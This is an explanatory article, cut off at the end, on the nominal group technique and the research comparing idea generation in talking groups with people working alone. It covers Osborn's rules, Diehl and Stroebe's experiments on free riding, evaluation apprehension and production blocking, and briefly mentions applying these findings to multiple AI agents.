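# Nominal Group Technique and Interactive Brainstorming: Why People, and Perhaps AI Agents, Generate More Ideas Apart

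## What is the nominal group technique, and what is it compared with?

The nominal group technique (NGT) is a meeting procedure for producing and ranking ideas that combines individual work and group discussion in a fixed order. Members first write down ideas silently and alone, then read them out one at a time, discuss what they mean, and vote in private on which matter most. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published it in 1971, according to *Ideometrics* (Rudan and Sheikh, 2025), a survey of more than seventy methods for producing and ranking ideas. Businesses, government agencies and health researchers have used it since.

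Much of the argument for the technique comes from a series of experiments that began in 1958. In most of them, people working separately produced more distinct ideas in total than the same number of people talking together. Anyone who sets several AI agents (running instances of a language model, each with its own instructions) to work on one problem must now also choose whether they work together or apart.

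### Osborn's rules and his claim

The belief that people think better together owes a good deal to Alex Osborn, a partner in the advertising agency Batten, Barton, Durstine and Osborn. He began running organised idea sessions there in 1938 or 1939 (his own books disagree), and the participants nicknamed them brainstorm sessions, because they were using the brain to storm a problem. Challenger, in *The Man Who Taught Brains to Storm*, reprints the four rules from Osborn's 1948 book *Your Creative Power*. In paraphrase:

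1. Nobody criticises an idea until the next day.
2. Wild ideas are welcome, since toning an idea down is easier than thinking one up.
3. Quantity counts, because a longer list is likelier to contain winners.
4. Members build on one another's ideas, improving one or joining two into a third.

Osborn wanted groups of five to ten people, senior and junior mixed, to work on a narrow question. His evidence was anecdotal. He reported that in one session ten people produced 87 ideas for the opening of a drugstore in 90 minutes, "many of them useless, some meritorious, and a few downright brilliant". That is fewer than nine ideas per person, and the anecdote includes no comparison with what the same ten people would have written alone.

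By 1957 he was making the bolder claim that an average member of a group that follows the rules will produce "twice as many ideas" as he or she would alone (quoted in Diehl and Stroebe, 1987, *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*). This claim can be tested because it is about each person's output.

Osborn saw the group brainstorm as only one of several phases of finding ideas. Byron (2012), in *Creative reflections on brainstorming*, quotes his complaint in the 1963 edition of *Applied Imagination* that too many people took it for the complete process. Byron also ran workshops in schools, universities and firms. Almost everyone there had attended a brainstorm, but when he asked what the guidelines were, usually no one answered. Experimenters normally read Osborn's rules to their subjects, so their results apply to brainstorming that follows those rules and may well overstate how well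 ordinary office brainstorms work.

### Interacting groups and nominal groups

Researchers test Osborn's claim by comparing two kinds of group. In an interacting group, which older papers often call a "real group", the members generate ideas by talking together. In a nominal group, each person works alone, and the experimenter then pools their lists and counts repeated ideas only once. The members are a group in name only and need never learn who the others were.

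Suppose four people each spend ten minutes on the question of how a town library could attract more visitors.

| Person | Ideas on the list | Ideas new to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Sunday opening, café, tool lending, homework club | 4 |
| Tom | café, author talks, later evenings | 2 |
| Ines | Sunday opening, tool lending, author talks, free parking, mobile library | 2 |
| Karl | café, homework club, chess nights | 1 |

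The lists hold fifteen entries. Six of them repeat an idea from an earlier list, so the nominal group scores nine.

Now suppose four other people discuss the same question for the same ten minutes and come up with seven different ideas. Their seven should be compared with nine, because nine is what four people would produce in the same working time if talking neither helped nor hindered them. The shortfall of two is the productivity loss. Seven is nearly double the average individual's 3.75, but that shows only that four people have more ideas than one. Comparing seven with fifteen would be unfair to the talking group, because people who hear each other seldom put forward the same idea twice, while people working apart cannot avoid it. If Osborn had been right about the average person, the talking group should have produced well over nine.

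Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block introduced this comparison in 1958, using four-person groups and twelve-minute sessions, and it has been the standard ever since. Scoring takes some judgement. In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe tape-recorded everyone, whether alone or in a group, and had an assistant copy each separate idea onto a card. A second person, who did not know which sets of cards came from talking groups, removed the repeats within each set. When another scorer checked a sample of the sets, the two agreed on 99.64 per cent of all possible pairs of cards. This figure makes the scoring look more reliable than it is, because most pairs of ideas are plainly different. A set of 80 cards contains 3,160 pairs, and at that rate the scorers would disagree on about eleven, enough to change a count by a few ideas.

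### The technique step by step

Delbecq, Van de Ven and David Gustafson set out the full procedure in their 1975 book, *Group Techniques for Program Planning*. Many practitioners know it from short guides that adapt the book. The guides agree on the order of the steps but differ on some important details.

The leader begins by presenting a single question in writing. University of Arkansas Extension's *The Nominal Group Technique* recommends groups of five to nine members, splitting any group larger than twelve or thirteen, and repeating the whole procedure for a second question. If members ask what the question means, the leader may illustrate how general or specific an answer should be but must not suggest an answer. Dunham's *Nominal Group Technique* explains that clarifying the task in detail can suggest solutions, and the group would then start from the leader's solutions.

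Next, members silently list their ideas in short phrases without looking at each other's sheets, and the leader writes too. Dunham's script allows five minutes for this, the Arkansas guide allows four to eight, and *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) gives an upper limit of twenty. The silence guards against interruption, pressure to conform or defer to rank, and settling on a few ideas too early. Dunham adds that seeing other people hard at work on the same task tends to spur a person on, a benefit missing from laboratory nominal groups, whose members sit in separate rooms.

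The leader then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person in turn and writing it on a flip chart in that person's own words. This continues, without comment from anyone, until the lists run out. A member with nothing to add passes and may come back in later. Taking one idea at a time stops a fluent speaker from filling the chart before the others have started, and by the end it is hard to tell from the chart whose idea was whose. Members may also "hitchhike" by noting down a new idea prompted by one on the chart and offering it when their turn comes. This is Osborn's fourth rule, applied after everyone has made a list.

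Next, the group goes through the chart item by item to make sure everyone understands each one. The Arkansas rule of thumb is two minutes per item, so a chart of 24 ideas could take 48 minutes. Working in order keeps the first few ideas, or the most contentious ones, from taking up too much of the meeting. Any member may explain an item, and its author need not defend it. Members may merge true duplicates, but the Arkansas guide tells leaders to resist combining many items under a few broad headings, because this loses the precision of the originals.

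Guides differ on how much disagreement to allow at this point. University of Arkansas Extension calls arguments unnecessary, since everyone will vote independently. In Dunham's version, the leader invites members to disagree, and the University of Kentucky's *Nominal Group Technique* encourages them to share thoughts for and against. *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (1987) gives some reason to side with Arkansas, reporting that even the slightest negative discussion can significantly influence the final vote. If so, one negative remark about an idea can undo some of the benefit of the silent stage.

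In the final step, members vote. Each member chooses the five items they consider most important, writes each on its own index card, and ranks the cards from 5 for the most important down to 1. The guides tell members to rank the most important card first, then the least important, then the most important of those left, and so on, so that they make the easy comparisons first. The leader collects the cards, shuffles them in Dunham's version, and records the ranks on a tally sheet. The cards are meant to keep votes private. Some groups instead vote by sticking coloured dots on the chart, which is quicker, but University of Arkansas Extension points out that a member may then feel pressure to put a dot beside an item that a supervisor or close friend proposed.

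The Arkansas guide includes a tally from six voters and 24 items. Each voter gives out 15 points (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), for a total of 90. Nine items received no points. Five of the others had the following results.

| Item | Ranks received | Voters | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5, 4, 5, 5, 3, 4 | 6 | 26 |
| 12 | 5, 4, 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 17 | 4, 3, 3, 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

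Item 3 comes first however the votes are counted, but the order of the items below it depends on the method. Dunham sums the points, as do McMillan and colleagues, which leaves items 1 and 5 tied. University of Arkansas Extension advises against this because the totals don't show that four people put item 1 in their top five, while all of item 5's points came from one person. It considers the number of voters a better guide to priority, and by that measure item 1 beats item 5 and item 17 beats item 12. A group that wants broad support could reasonably read the same results differently from a group looking for one strong proposal. Some versions add a short discussion of the tally and a second vote. Whether such a vote picks the best ideas is a separate question from whether it treats members fairly.

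The Arkansas estimate is at least 45 minutes to an hour per question. Dunham's opening statement includes a request for 90 minutes of members' time, and McMillan and colleagues mention a pharmacy study that set a two-hour limit.

### Two things with nearly the same name

A group using the nominal group technique (NGT) interacts for most of the meeting, unlike a nominal group, which never interacts. Boddy, in *The Nominal Group Technique*, derives the name from the first stage, when participants sit together but work as "a group in name only", and he describes the rest of the process as highly interactive. The mixture was deliberate, as Boddy reports that in 1971 Van de Ven and Delbecq judged that groups solve problems best when members work separately to find facts and ideas, then give structured feedback and discuss, then work separately again for the final vote. NGT is therefore a hybrid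 procedure, meaning one in which members work first alone and then together.

The terms "nominal group" and "NGT" are easily confused. Researchers in health care often write "a nominal group" for a meeting that uses NGT, and McMillan and colleagues do so throughout. The evidence gets confused too. Boddy cites the 1958 experiment of Taylor, Berry and Block as showing that group participation inhibits creative thinking compared with silent techniques such as NGT. But the people in that experiment who did not talk worked entirely alone. No one read ideas out round a table or voted on them, and NGT did not yet exist.

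So the nominal-group result does not automatically apply to NGT. In a typical experiment, members of a nominal group spend the whole session, twelve or fifteen minutes, producing ideas. In an hour-long NGT meeting, they may write for five minutes and spend the rest listening, explaining and voting. Hearing other people's ideas may prompt ones they would not have had alone, but it may equally distract them or pull everyone towards the same few themes. A nominal group in the laboratory also stops at the pooled list, so its score doesn't measure how well people choose from one. The nominal-group experiments do support NGT's silent first step, if we reasonably assume that people write much the same things alone in a room as they do silently at a table. Support for the remaining steps has to come from tests of NGT itself, the best known of which dates from 1974.

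Planners often mention a third procedure alongside these two, the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The members of a Delphi panel never meet, and they answer written questionnaires anonymously. After each round, the organisers send them the panel's median rating and a selection of comments, and the members rate the items again.

### How researchers score a list of ideas

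The most common measure is the number of non-redundant ideas, such as the nine in the library example. Psychologists who study individual creativity call this fluency. Thompson (2003), in *Improving the Creativity of Organizational Work Groups*, defines it as the number of different ideas a person can generate and agrees with Osborn that quantity often leads to quality.

To measure quality, raters give each idea a mark, and researchers combine the marks into one score. They have used several rules for doing this, and different rules can rank the same two lists in opposite ways. In an invented example where 5 is the best mark, the first list has nine ideas, marked 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the second has five, marked 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2.

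| Yardstick | What it measures | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundant ideas | how many different ideas there are | 9 | 5 |
| Total quality | the sum of all the marks | 24 | 16 |
| Average quality | the sum divided by the number of ideas | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Number of good ideas | how many reach a cutoff, here 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Quality of the best idea | the highest mark | 4 | 5 |

Total quality is the number of ideas multiplied by their average rating, and it nearly always follows quantity because averages vary far less than counts do. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, average originality stayed between 2.43 and 2.52 on a five-point scale in all four conditions, while the number of ideas varied more than threefold. On a scale that starts at 1, even a worthless idea adds a point to the total. To match a group with 60 ideas averaging 2.5, a group with 30 ideas would need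 a perfect 5 for every one. When Diehl and Stroebe reviewed earlier experiments, nominal groups had higher total quality in all six that measured it, but these results add little to what the counts of ideas had already shown. The other quality measures showed no consistent pattern.

Average quality has the opposite fault, because it lowers the score of a group that follows Osborn's instructions. A member who suggests three silly ideas on the way to a good one brings the average down, even though the group loses nothing by discarding the silly ones.

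Diehl and Stroebe preferred to count good ideas, because producing good ideas is what brainstorming is for. Their raters marked each idea for originality and feasibility, with 1 as the best mark, and an idea counted as good if it scored 1 on one scale and no worse than 2 on the other. The number of good ideas correlated with the total number of ideas at 0.82, which leaves about a third of the variation in good ideas unexplained. They concluded that quality ratings were not worth the labour and dropped them from the rest of their experiments. That was a large step to take on evidence from 48 schoolboys in twelve groups of four. The marks were also fairly loose, since two raters counted as agreeing whenever their marks were within one point of each other on a five-point scale.

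The raters' criteria also matter. Challenger objects to a 1963 study of research scientists and 3M executives because it scored ideas from 0 to 4 for probability, whereas Osborn had asked people for their craziest ideas and meant to judge them later. Such a scale may give low scores to the wild ideas that the second rule invites. The objection applies to some extent to any single quality score, but not to a count of different ideas.

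Someone who will carry out just one idea cares only about the quality of the best one. That quality rises much more slowly with the number of ideas than their total quality does. If scores were spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 100, doubling the number of ideas from ten to twenty would double the total score on average, but the best score would rise only from about 91 to about 95.

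## How many more ideas do people produce apart than together?

Taylor, Berry and Block ran the first comparison at Yale with 96 men. Twelve groups of four brainstormed aloud on three problems, and the other 48 men worked alone on the same problems in the same order. Everyone followed Osborn's four rules. Afterwards the experimenters randomly sorted the 48 men who had worked alone into twelve nominal groups. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked. They also had a larger number of unusual ideas and higher totals on three scores that weighted ideas for quality in different ways.

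Osborn claimed that each person would produce twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In the library example, where people working alone averaged 3.75 ideas, a talking group of four would then produce about 30. At the Yale ratio, it would produce about five, compared with nine for the nominal group.

Product Talk's *Brainstorming*, a practitioner's commentary on the research, points out that the talking groups still produced more ideas than one person working alone. They fell short only of the combined lists of four people working alone.

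### Twenty-two experiments

In 1987 Diehl and Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared nominal groups, whose members work alone, with groups that talked. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and talking groups did so in none. The other four, which found no difference, all used two-person groups.

| Group size | Experiments | Nominal groups ahead | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
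| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 5, 7 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With three or more members, nominal groups produced more ideas than interactive groups every time. Two people may lose few or no ideas by talking, although a small experiment can show a tie even when there is a modest difference.

The last row shows a 1970 experiment by Thomas Bouchard and Melana Hare, which compared talking groups of five, seven and nine people with nominal groups of the same sizes. The nominal groups' lead grew with group size. Osborn recommended groups of five to ten people and the NGT guides recommend five to nine, which is the range where open discussion loses the most ideas. This is a reason to include a silent writing stage at those sizes, and it suggests that a manager who wants people to talk from the start should put them in pairs.

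A tally like this shows which groups produced more ideas, but not how many more. In his dissertation *From Quantity to Quality*, Rietzschel (2005) judges that nominal groups can easily generate twice as many ideas as interacting ones. That is a rule of thumb for groups of about four, since the gap changes with group size.

The results for quality depended on how it was measured. Total quality, like the number of ideas, favoured nominal groups. Four of the experiments on Diehl and Stroebe's list reported average quality, and in all four the result varied with the topic, the kind of participant or the experimental condition. Of the eight results that counted good or original ideas, five favoured nominal groups, two were mixed and one was a tie. So people working apart probably produce more good ideas, because they produce more ideas overall, but there is little evidence that their ideas are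 better on average.

### What makes the gap wider or narrower

In 1991 Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas published a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. According to Byron, it covered 20 studies going back 25 years. Talking groups were significantly less productive than nominal groups in both the quantity and quality of their ideas. Mullen and his colleagues called the long popularity of brainstorming "unequivocally and substantively misguided".

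They also looked at which features of an experiment went with a larger loss, and found four:

- larger groups
- an experimenter who stayed in the room
- members who spoke their ideas into a tape recorder, where others wrote them down
- a nominal group whose members were truly alone, where other experiments had them work side by side without talking

The effect of group size agrees with what Bouchard and Hare found. The effect of writing suggests that some of the loss comes from speaking, and that groups could avoid that loss by sharing ideas in writing.

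The last condition matters for NGT because its members write silently at one table. Mullen and his colleagues found that nominal groups had a smaller lead over talking groups when their members sat together than when they worked alone. This suggests that silent company slightly reduces the number of ideas, whereas Dunham's guide says that the sight of other people hard at work motivates a person. The evidence is indirect because it compares experiments that may have differed in other ways too. A leader who wants the longest possible list could still reasonably ask people to write before they arrive.

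Mullen's group and Diehl and Stroebe both accepted that the gap existed, but they disagreed sharply over what these patterns imply about its causes. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of the field, describes three phases of research. Researchers first compared how many ideas people produce apart and together, then studied why talking reduces the number so much, and then turned to the quality of ideas.

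### The 1974 test of the nominal group technique

None of this tests NGT itself, which combines silent work with a good deal of discussion. Van de Ven and Delbecq, who had devised the technique, ran the best-known early test in 1974. They divided 420 people into 60 groups of seven, a size they considered typical of real teams, and assigned 20 groups to each of three methods. Each group had to write a job description for part-time student counsellors in university dormitories.

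The NGT groups followed the usual steps. The interacting groups proposed solutions and argued over them in an unstructured discussion. The Delphi participants answered a questionnaire by post, then received a second one based on everyone's answers and voted on the proposals. Van de Ven and Delbecq expected NGT to do best and the interacting groups worst. They scored each method on the number of different ideas and on member satisfaction. The student summary *The effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting group decision making processes* (2014) describes this study.

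| Comparison | Different ideas | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| NGT and interacting | NGT significantly ahead, the widest gap of the three | NGT significantly higher |
| Delphi and interacting | Delphi significantly ahead | no significant difference |
| NGT and Delphi | no significant difference | NGT significantly higher |

The interacting groups in this experiment debated proposals as they went, so they were not brainstorming in Osborn's sense. The result shows that NGT beats an ordinary meeting, which is the comparison most organisations need, but it does not show how NGT would do against a well-run brainstorm.

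The experiment also had no nominal group in the laboratory sense. Delphi comes closest, since its members also produced their ideas apart. NGT and Delphi groups produced about the same number of ideas, which suggests that sitting together, hearing the ideas read out and discussing them had little effect on the number. Meeting face to face does seem to have made participants more satisfied. In exit interviews, Delphi participants complained that they had missed contact with other people and the chance to discuss ideas in depth.

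The satisfaction result has not held up as well as the count of ideas. Of two other experiments that compared NGT-style groups with interacting ones, one found no difference in satisfaction and the other found the interacting groups happier. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to how well a group performs. Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, gave 324 students four questions with known answers, such as the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound. Some students worked in groups of three, seven or eleven using a version of NGT or Delphi, and others worked alone. Everyone made three estimates of each answer, and the experimenters took the average as the group's answer. NGT groups were significantly less accurate than both the Delphi groups and the students working alone, yet their members gave the most favourable ratings for effectiveness,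 satisfaction and freedom to take part.

This was an unusual use of NGT, because there was no vote and members estimated facts instead of listing ideas. It therefore provides little evidence about NGT as a way of generating ideas, but it does show that people can rate a procedure most highly when it has worked worst for them. Members of groups of eleven also felt less free to contribute than members of groups of seven, which agrees with the guides' advice to split a large group.

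### Are the experiments fair to brainstorming?

Osborn's defenders reply that most of these experiments never tested what he recommended. Blomstrom's 2000 dissertation, *The Effects of Training on Brainstorming*, describes the fullest version of this argument, which Isaksen and Beaton made in 1991 after reviewing 50 studies. Of the 50, 45 used college students, and the problems were mostly artificial ones in which the participants had no stake. Only seven studies gave at least 30 minutes of instruction in brainstorming, and the groups often had no leader, whereas every group Osborn described had one. Researchers mostly counted ideas, although an organisation usually wants one good solution.

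The complaint about students is the easiest to check, because some researchers studied company employees. In *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963) recruited 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M. Each person worked on some problems alone and on a matched set in a group of four. Nominal groups again produced more ideas. Because the same people worked both ways, this result cannot be due to more fluent people happening to work alone.

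In *Performance and Perceptions of Brainstormers in an Organizational Setting*, Paulus, Ortega and Larey (1995) asked employees who already had considerable training in teamwork to brainstorm about an issue from their own jobs. The employees worked both alone and in groups of four, half starting alone and half in a group. The results were consistent with those from the laboratory.

Some of the student topics were serious. In a 1972 experiment, Dillon, Graham and Aidells asked what an individual could do to bring about change while a war was escalating and people across the country were reacting intensely to it. Diehl and Stroebe asked German schoolboys how to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, which they describe as an important topic for these students. In both experiments, people produced more ideas apart than together.

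One experiment supports the defenders of group brainstorming. In 1960 Cohen, Whitmyre and Funk gave people a ten-hour course in creative thinking, then paired some of them with partners they had ranked among their favourites. These pairs produced more ideas than any other participants, including trained people who worked alone and had their lists pooled, but only on problems that affected them personally. The usual gap between working together and apart is smallest or absent in pairs, so the result cannot be applied to a group of seven.

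Blomstrom tested training with 68 groups of up to four people, giving some about seven minutes of instruction, others about fifteen, and the rest none. Training increased the number of ideas, and the longer session helped talking groups more than the shorter one, but nominal groups still produced more overall. Neither training nor the type of group affected the quality of the ideas. Isaksen and Beaton could fairly object that fifteen minutes is only half of their minimum.

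Much longer training has larger effects. In a 1988 study by Firestien and McCowan, groups whose members had completed 32.5 hours of a creativity course averaged more than 27 ideas, almost double the 14 of untrained groups. That difference is roughly the size of the gap between talking and nominal groups. But both sets of groups talked, so the study doesn't show whether trained people would have produced even more ideas apart. Cohen and his colleagues found that training also raised the output of nominal groups. In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, a ten-minute film of a fluent four-man brainstorming group lowered output overall, possibly because it intimidated viewers, though people who worked alone benefited more from it than groups did.

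Skilled leadership has the best record among remedies for the loss. Oxley, Dzindolet and Paulus found in 1996 that nominal groups and groups with highly trained facilitators both produced more ideas than the other groups. The groups with these facilitators were especially productive in the last 15 to 20 minutes. So a skilled facilitator may be able to close the gap, but that is still far short of the doubling Osborn claimed. Stroebe and Diehl had similarly concluded in a 1994 review that the best remedies until then had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone.

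The laboratory sessions lasted 12 or 15 minutes, but Byron writes that people in organisations usually spend 20 to 60 minutes generating ideas. Byron has noticed in workshops that familiar answers come first and more interesting ones later, when most people have stopped contributing and would like to leave. If talking helps a group to keep going, a short experiment would miss that benefit.

A 2012 experiment gives this objection some support. 31 nominal groups and 28 talking groups of three or four people worked for two ten-minute periods. The nominal groups produced more ideas in the first period but not in the second. Members of the talking groups reported feeling more cohesive afterwards, which may matter to a team that has to carry out its ideas together.

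The talking groups only matched the people working alone in the second period, so they were still behind overall after twenty minutes. This timing suits NGT rather well, because its silent stage usually falls within the period when working alone has its clearest advantage, and the talk starts as that advantage fades.

Isaksen and Beaton also argued that brainstorming should be compared with other ways of running a group, because a nominal group is an individual technique. This would matter if the aim were to find the best kind of meeting. But someone who has seven people and an hour could also have them write alone, and the experiments show how many fewer ideas people produce in a discussion.

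Osborn came close to conceding the point. In the 1963 edition of *Applied Imagination*, he wrote that individual ideation "is usually more usable and can be just as productive". He recommended working alone, then as a group, then alone again, which is nearly the order that NGT follows. His rules have fared better than his claim about groups. In early experiments, groups that followed the rules produced more and better ideas than groups without them. When researchers compared nominal groups with interactive ones, the nominal groups normally followed the rules too, so the evidence against talking in a group doesn't count against deferring judgement.

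**What organisations want from a brainstorm.** Robert Sutton and Andrew Hargadon made a more basic objection in 1996. They argued that researchers had judged brainstorming meetings on how efficiently they produced ideas, without asking how or why organisations held them. In a study of the product design firm IDEO, they reported six consequences of brainstorming for the firm, its engineers and its clients, including impressing clients, that the experimental literature had missed or had not counted as forms of effectiveness.

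This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from idea counts that a firm should stop holding brainstorms. But Sutton and Hargadon described one firm and had no comparison group, so they could not show that the benefits came from generating ideas aloud. Engineers who wrote their ideas first and talked afterwards might impress a client just as much. The study also gives no reason to think that IDEO's groups produced more ideas than the same engineers would have separately. Rietzschel takes up another part of the objection, that a firm needs a few good ideas it can carry out, by asking whether a longer list leads to a better choice.

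### Why people still believe in talking groups

Most people expect to do better in a group. Blomstrom describes four 1997 studies by Rowatt, Nesselroade, Beggan and Allison in which participants expected to have more ideas, and more creative ones, in a group than alone. They also thought brainstorming would help other people more than it would help them. Psychologists call the mistaken belief that groups are more creative the illusion of group productivity.

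Stroebe, Diehl and Abakoumkin offered one explanation in 1992. People like to think well of their own performance, and after a group session they find it hard to tell which ideas were theirs. Someone who worked alone has a list of only their own ideas and can't make that mistake. A group member can sincerely remember thinking of an idea that a colleague voiced first, and so overestimate their own contribution.

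Bernard Nijstad and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam offer another explanation for why the illusion persists. In *The illusion of group productivity* (2005), they conclude that people in groups experience fewer failures, meaning moments when they try to think of an idea and nothing comes (reported in Jarrett, 2006, *Why do we still believe in group brainstorming?*). A person alone has to sit through every such moment, but in a group somebody else is usually talking, so a member who has run out of ideas may hardly notice.

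Nijstad and his colleagues tested this in three studies. People who had worked in groups reported fewer failures than people who had worked alone, and this difference statistically accounted for their greater satisfaction. When the researchers changed the conditions so that people experienced more or fewer failures, satisfaction changed too, which makes it less likely that some other enjoyable feature of group work explained the result. The studies explain why people are pleased with a group session. They don't directly explain why people believe the group had more ideas, though that is an easy conclusion to draw after an hour in which ideas never seemed to stop.

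Members of a talking group may also overrate its output simply because they compare it with what one of them could have written alone. The talking groups at Yale did produce more ideas than a single person did. To see the shortfall, members would need to compare their list with the pooled list of the same number of people working apart, with repeats removed.

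## Why do groups that talk produce fewer ideas?

By the 1980s few researchers doubted that talking groups produce fewer ideas than nominal groups, but they disagreed about why. They had three possible explanations, each based on something that affects people in conversation but not people working alone.

Production blocking is the simplest explanation. Only one member of a group can speak at a time, and while the others wait, they may forget an idea or decide it is not worth saying. Evaluation apprehension is the fear of being judged, which may lead members to keep back ideas that could make them look foolish, even though Osborn's rules forbid criticism. Free riding means contributing less because the output is pooled. Nobody can tell who supplied what, and a member may feel that the others will think of enough ideas on their own.

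| Explanation | What should shrink the gap |
|---|---|
| Production blocking | letting everyone speak whenever they have an idea |
| Evaluation apprehension | making sure the other members can't hear or judge, or making people who work alone feel just as judged |
| Free riding | checking each member's own output |

All three explanations predict that larger groups lose more ideas, because the wait is longer, the audience is bigger and each person's share is less visible. The widening gap that Bouchard and Hare found is therefore not evidence for one over the others.

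Other early experiments were nearly as hard to interpret. In 1969 Collaros and Anderson told the members of some groups that everyone else present had experience with such groups. These members produced the fewest ideas, and groups that heard nothing about experience produced the most. Fear of judgement could explain this, but Diehl and Stroebe pointed out that free riding could too, since a person surrounded by experts may think their own ideas unnecessary. Harkins and Petty showed in 1982 that free riding does happen. They asked people to write uses for an object on cards and drop them into a shared container, so that no card could be traced. People who thought each member had a different object wrote more uses than people who thought everyone had the same one. But Harkins and Petty did not compare talking groups with nominal groups, so they could not say how much of the difference between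 the two free riding explains.

### Holding each person to account

People who work alone normally assume that the experimenter will look at their own list, while people in a group assume that the experimenter will look at the group's. Diehl and Stroebe separated these expectations from the way people worked in the first of four experiments at the University of Tübingen, published in 1987. Of their 48 schoolboys, half talked in groups of four and half worked alone, all for 15 minutes. In each half, some boys heard that the experimenters would assess each person's output, and the rest heard that they would assess only the combined output of four people.

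| Average number of different ideas | Personal assessment | Collective assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Talking groups | 32.33 | 23.66 |
| Nominal groups | 84.33 | 64.66 |

Personal assessment raised the output of talking groups by about 37 per cent, so some free riding probably occurs. But it also raised the output of nominal groups by 30 per cent, and nominal groups still produced 2.6 times as many ideas as the talking groups.

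The usual experiment in effect compares talking groups assessed collectively with nominal groups assessed personally, and the nominal groups produce about 61 more ideas. Assessing the talkers personally raises their output by about 9 ideas, while assessing the nominal groups collectively lowers theirs by about 20. On these figures, free riding accounts for between a seventh and a third of the usual gap.

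The researchers also reported that whether people talked or worked alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variance in scores (how much the scores differed from one another), while the type of assessment accounted for 8 per cent. These shares depend on how strongly the experimenters vary each factor, and the assessment instructions were not very strong. Five of the 24 boys who should have expected personal assessment thought the assessment was collective. A clearer instruction might have had a larger effect, but probably not one ten times as large.

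Free riding may matter little here because suggesting an idea takes almost no effort, and the boys had to stay for the full 15 minutes whatever they did. By contrast, the best-known demonstrations of people slacking in groups involve pulling ropes, clapping and shouting, which are tiring.

### Being judged

In their second experiment, Diehl and Stroebe tested whether fear of judgement reduces the number of ideas at all. Maginn and Harris had found no significant effect in 1980 when they told people working alone that three judges behind a one-way mirror were listening and rating their ideas. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that the topics were too harmless. One asked what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb on each hand, and answers to that reveal little that people would fear being judged for.

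So they gave 36 male psychology students either harmless topics, such as improving television entertainment, or topics where an answer might offend fellow students, such as reducing the number of guest workers. Everyone worked alone. Some heard that judges behind a mirror would rate their ideas, some saw a video camera and heard that the tape would be shown in social psychology classes, and the rest had neither judges nor a camera.

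Students whom nobody was judging averaged 46.5 ideas per topic, while those who expected judges or a class audience averaged about 26. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the drop was about as large for harmless topics as for awkward ones, so the conflict with Maginn and Harris remains unexplained. The students who expected judgement did not report feeling less at ease.

People who expected someone to check their individual output produced more ideas in the first experiment but fewer in the second. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people respond to what they think the assessor wants. The schoolboys in the first experiment expected the experimenters to count their ideas, so they offered more. The students in the second expected someone to judge how good their ideas were, and they seem to have censored themselves. A manager who announces that she will read everyone's list could therefore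 get more ideas or fewer, depending on whether people think she cares about the number or the quality.

A fall of almost half is about the size of the usual gap between talking groups and people working alone. If members of a talking group feel as exposed as those students did, evaluation apprehension could explain the whole loss. The third experiment tested this with sixty-four psychology students, who worked on the guest-worker topic in talking groups or alone, with or without judges and a camera, and under personal or collective assessment. The researchers reasoned that if talking already makes people anxious, adding judges should do less harm to talking groups than to people working alone.

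| Average number of different ideas | Collective assessment | Personal assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Talking groups, no judges | 34.50 | 52.50 |
| Talking groups, judges | 36.00 | 40.00 |
| Nominal groups, no judges | 82.00 | 102.00 |
| Nominal groups, judges | 78.00 | 66.00 |

Judges significantly reduced the number of ideas only among people who expected personal assessment. Among them, the nominal groups produced 36 fewer ideas and the talking groups 12.5 fewer, as evaluation apprehension predicts. The difference between the two losses was far from statistically significant, but there were only two groups in each of the eight conditions, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Diehl and Stroebe acknowledged that the small sample might explain the lack of significance.

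Whether people talked or worked alone had a much clearer effect, accounting for more than 70 per cent of the variance. Even the worst nominal condition produced more ideas (66) than the best talking condition (52.5). Fear of judgement and free riding both affected output, but neither came close to removing the gap.

### Making people wait

That left production blocking, which is hard to test because a group can't hold a conversation without taking turns. So in their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe had people work alone but still wait their turn. If waiting causes the loss, people in separate rooms who have to wait should do as badly as a talking group.

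In one experiment, 60 psychology students, divided into same-sex groups of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some groups talked round a table, and some students worked alone. The others sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights, one for each member of the group. When someone spoke, a sensor switched on that person's light in every room, and it went off after a second and a half of silence.

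The researchers used the lights in three ways. Some students could speak only when every light was off, and heard the others through earphones. Others followed the same rule without earphones, so they waited for people they couldn't hear. The rest could ignore the lights and speak at any time. Everyone practised for eight minutes on another topic, then worked for 15 minutes, expecting to be assessed individually.

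| Condition | Had to wait for a turn | Heard the others | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking round a table | yes | yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | yes | yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | yes | no | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | no | no | 102.67 |
| Working alone | no | no | 106.00 |

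The three conditions in which people waited averaged 46 ideas, and the two in which they did not averaged 104. A follow-up test of every pair of conditions found significant differences between these two sets of conditions and none within them.

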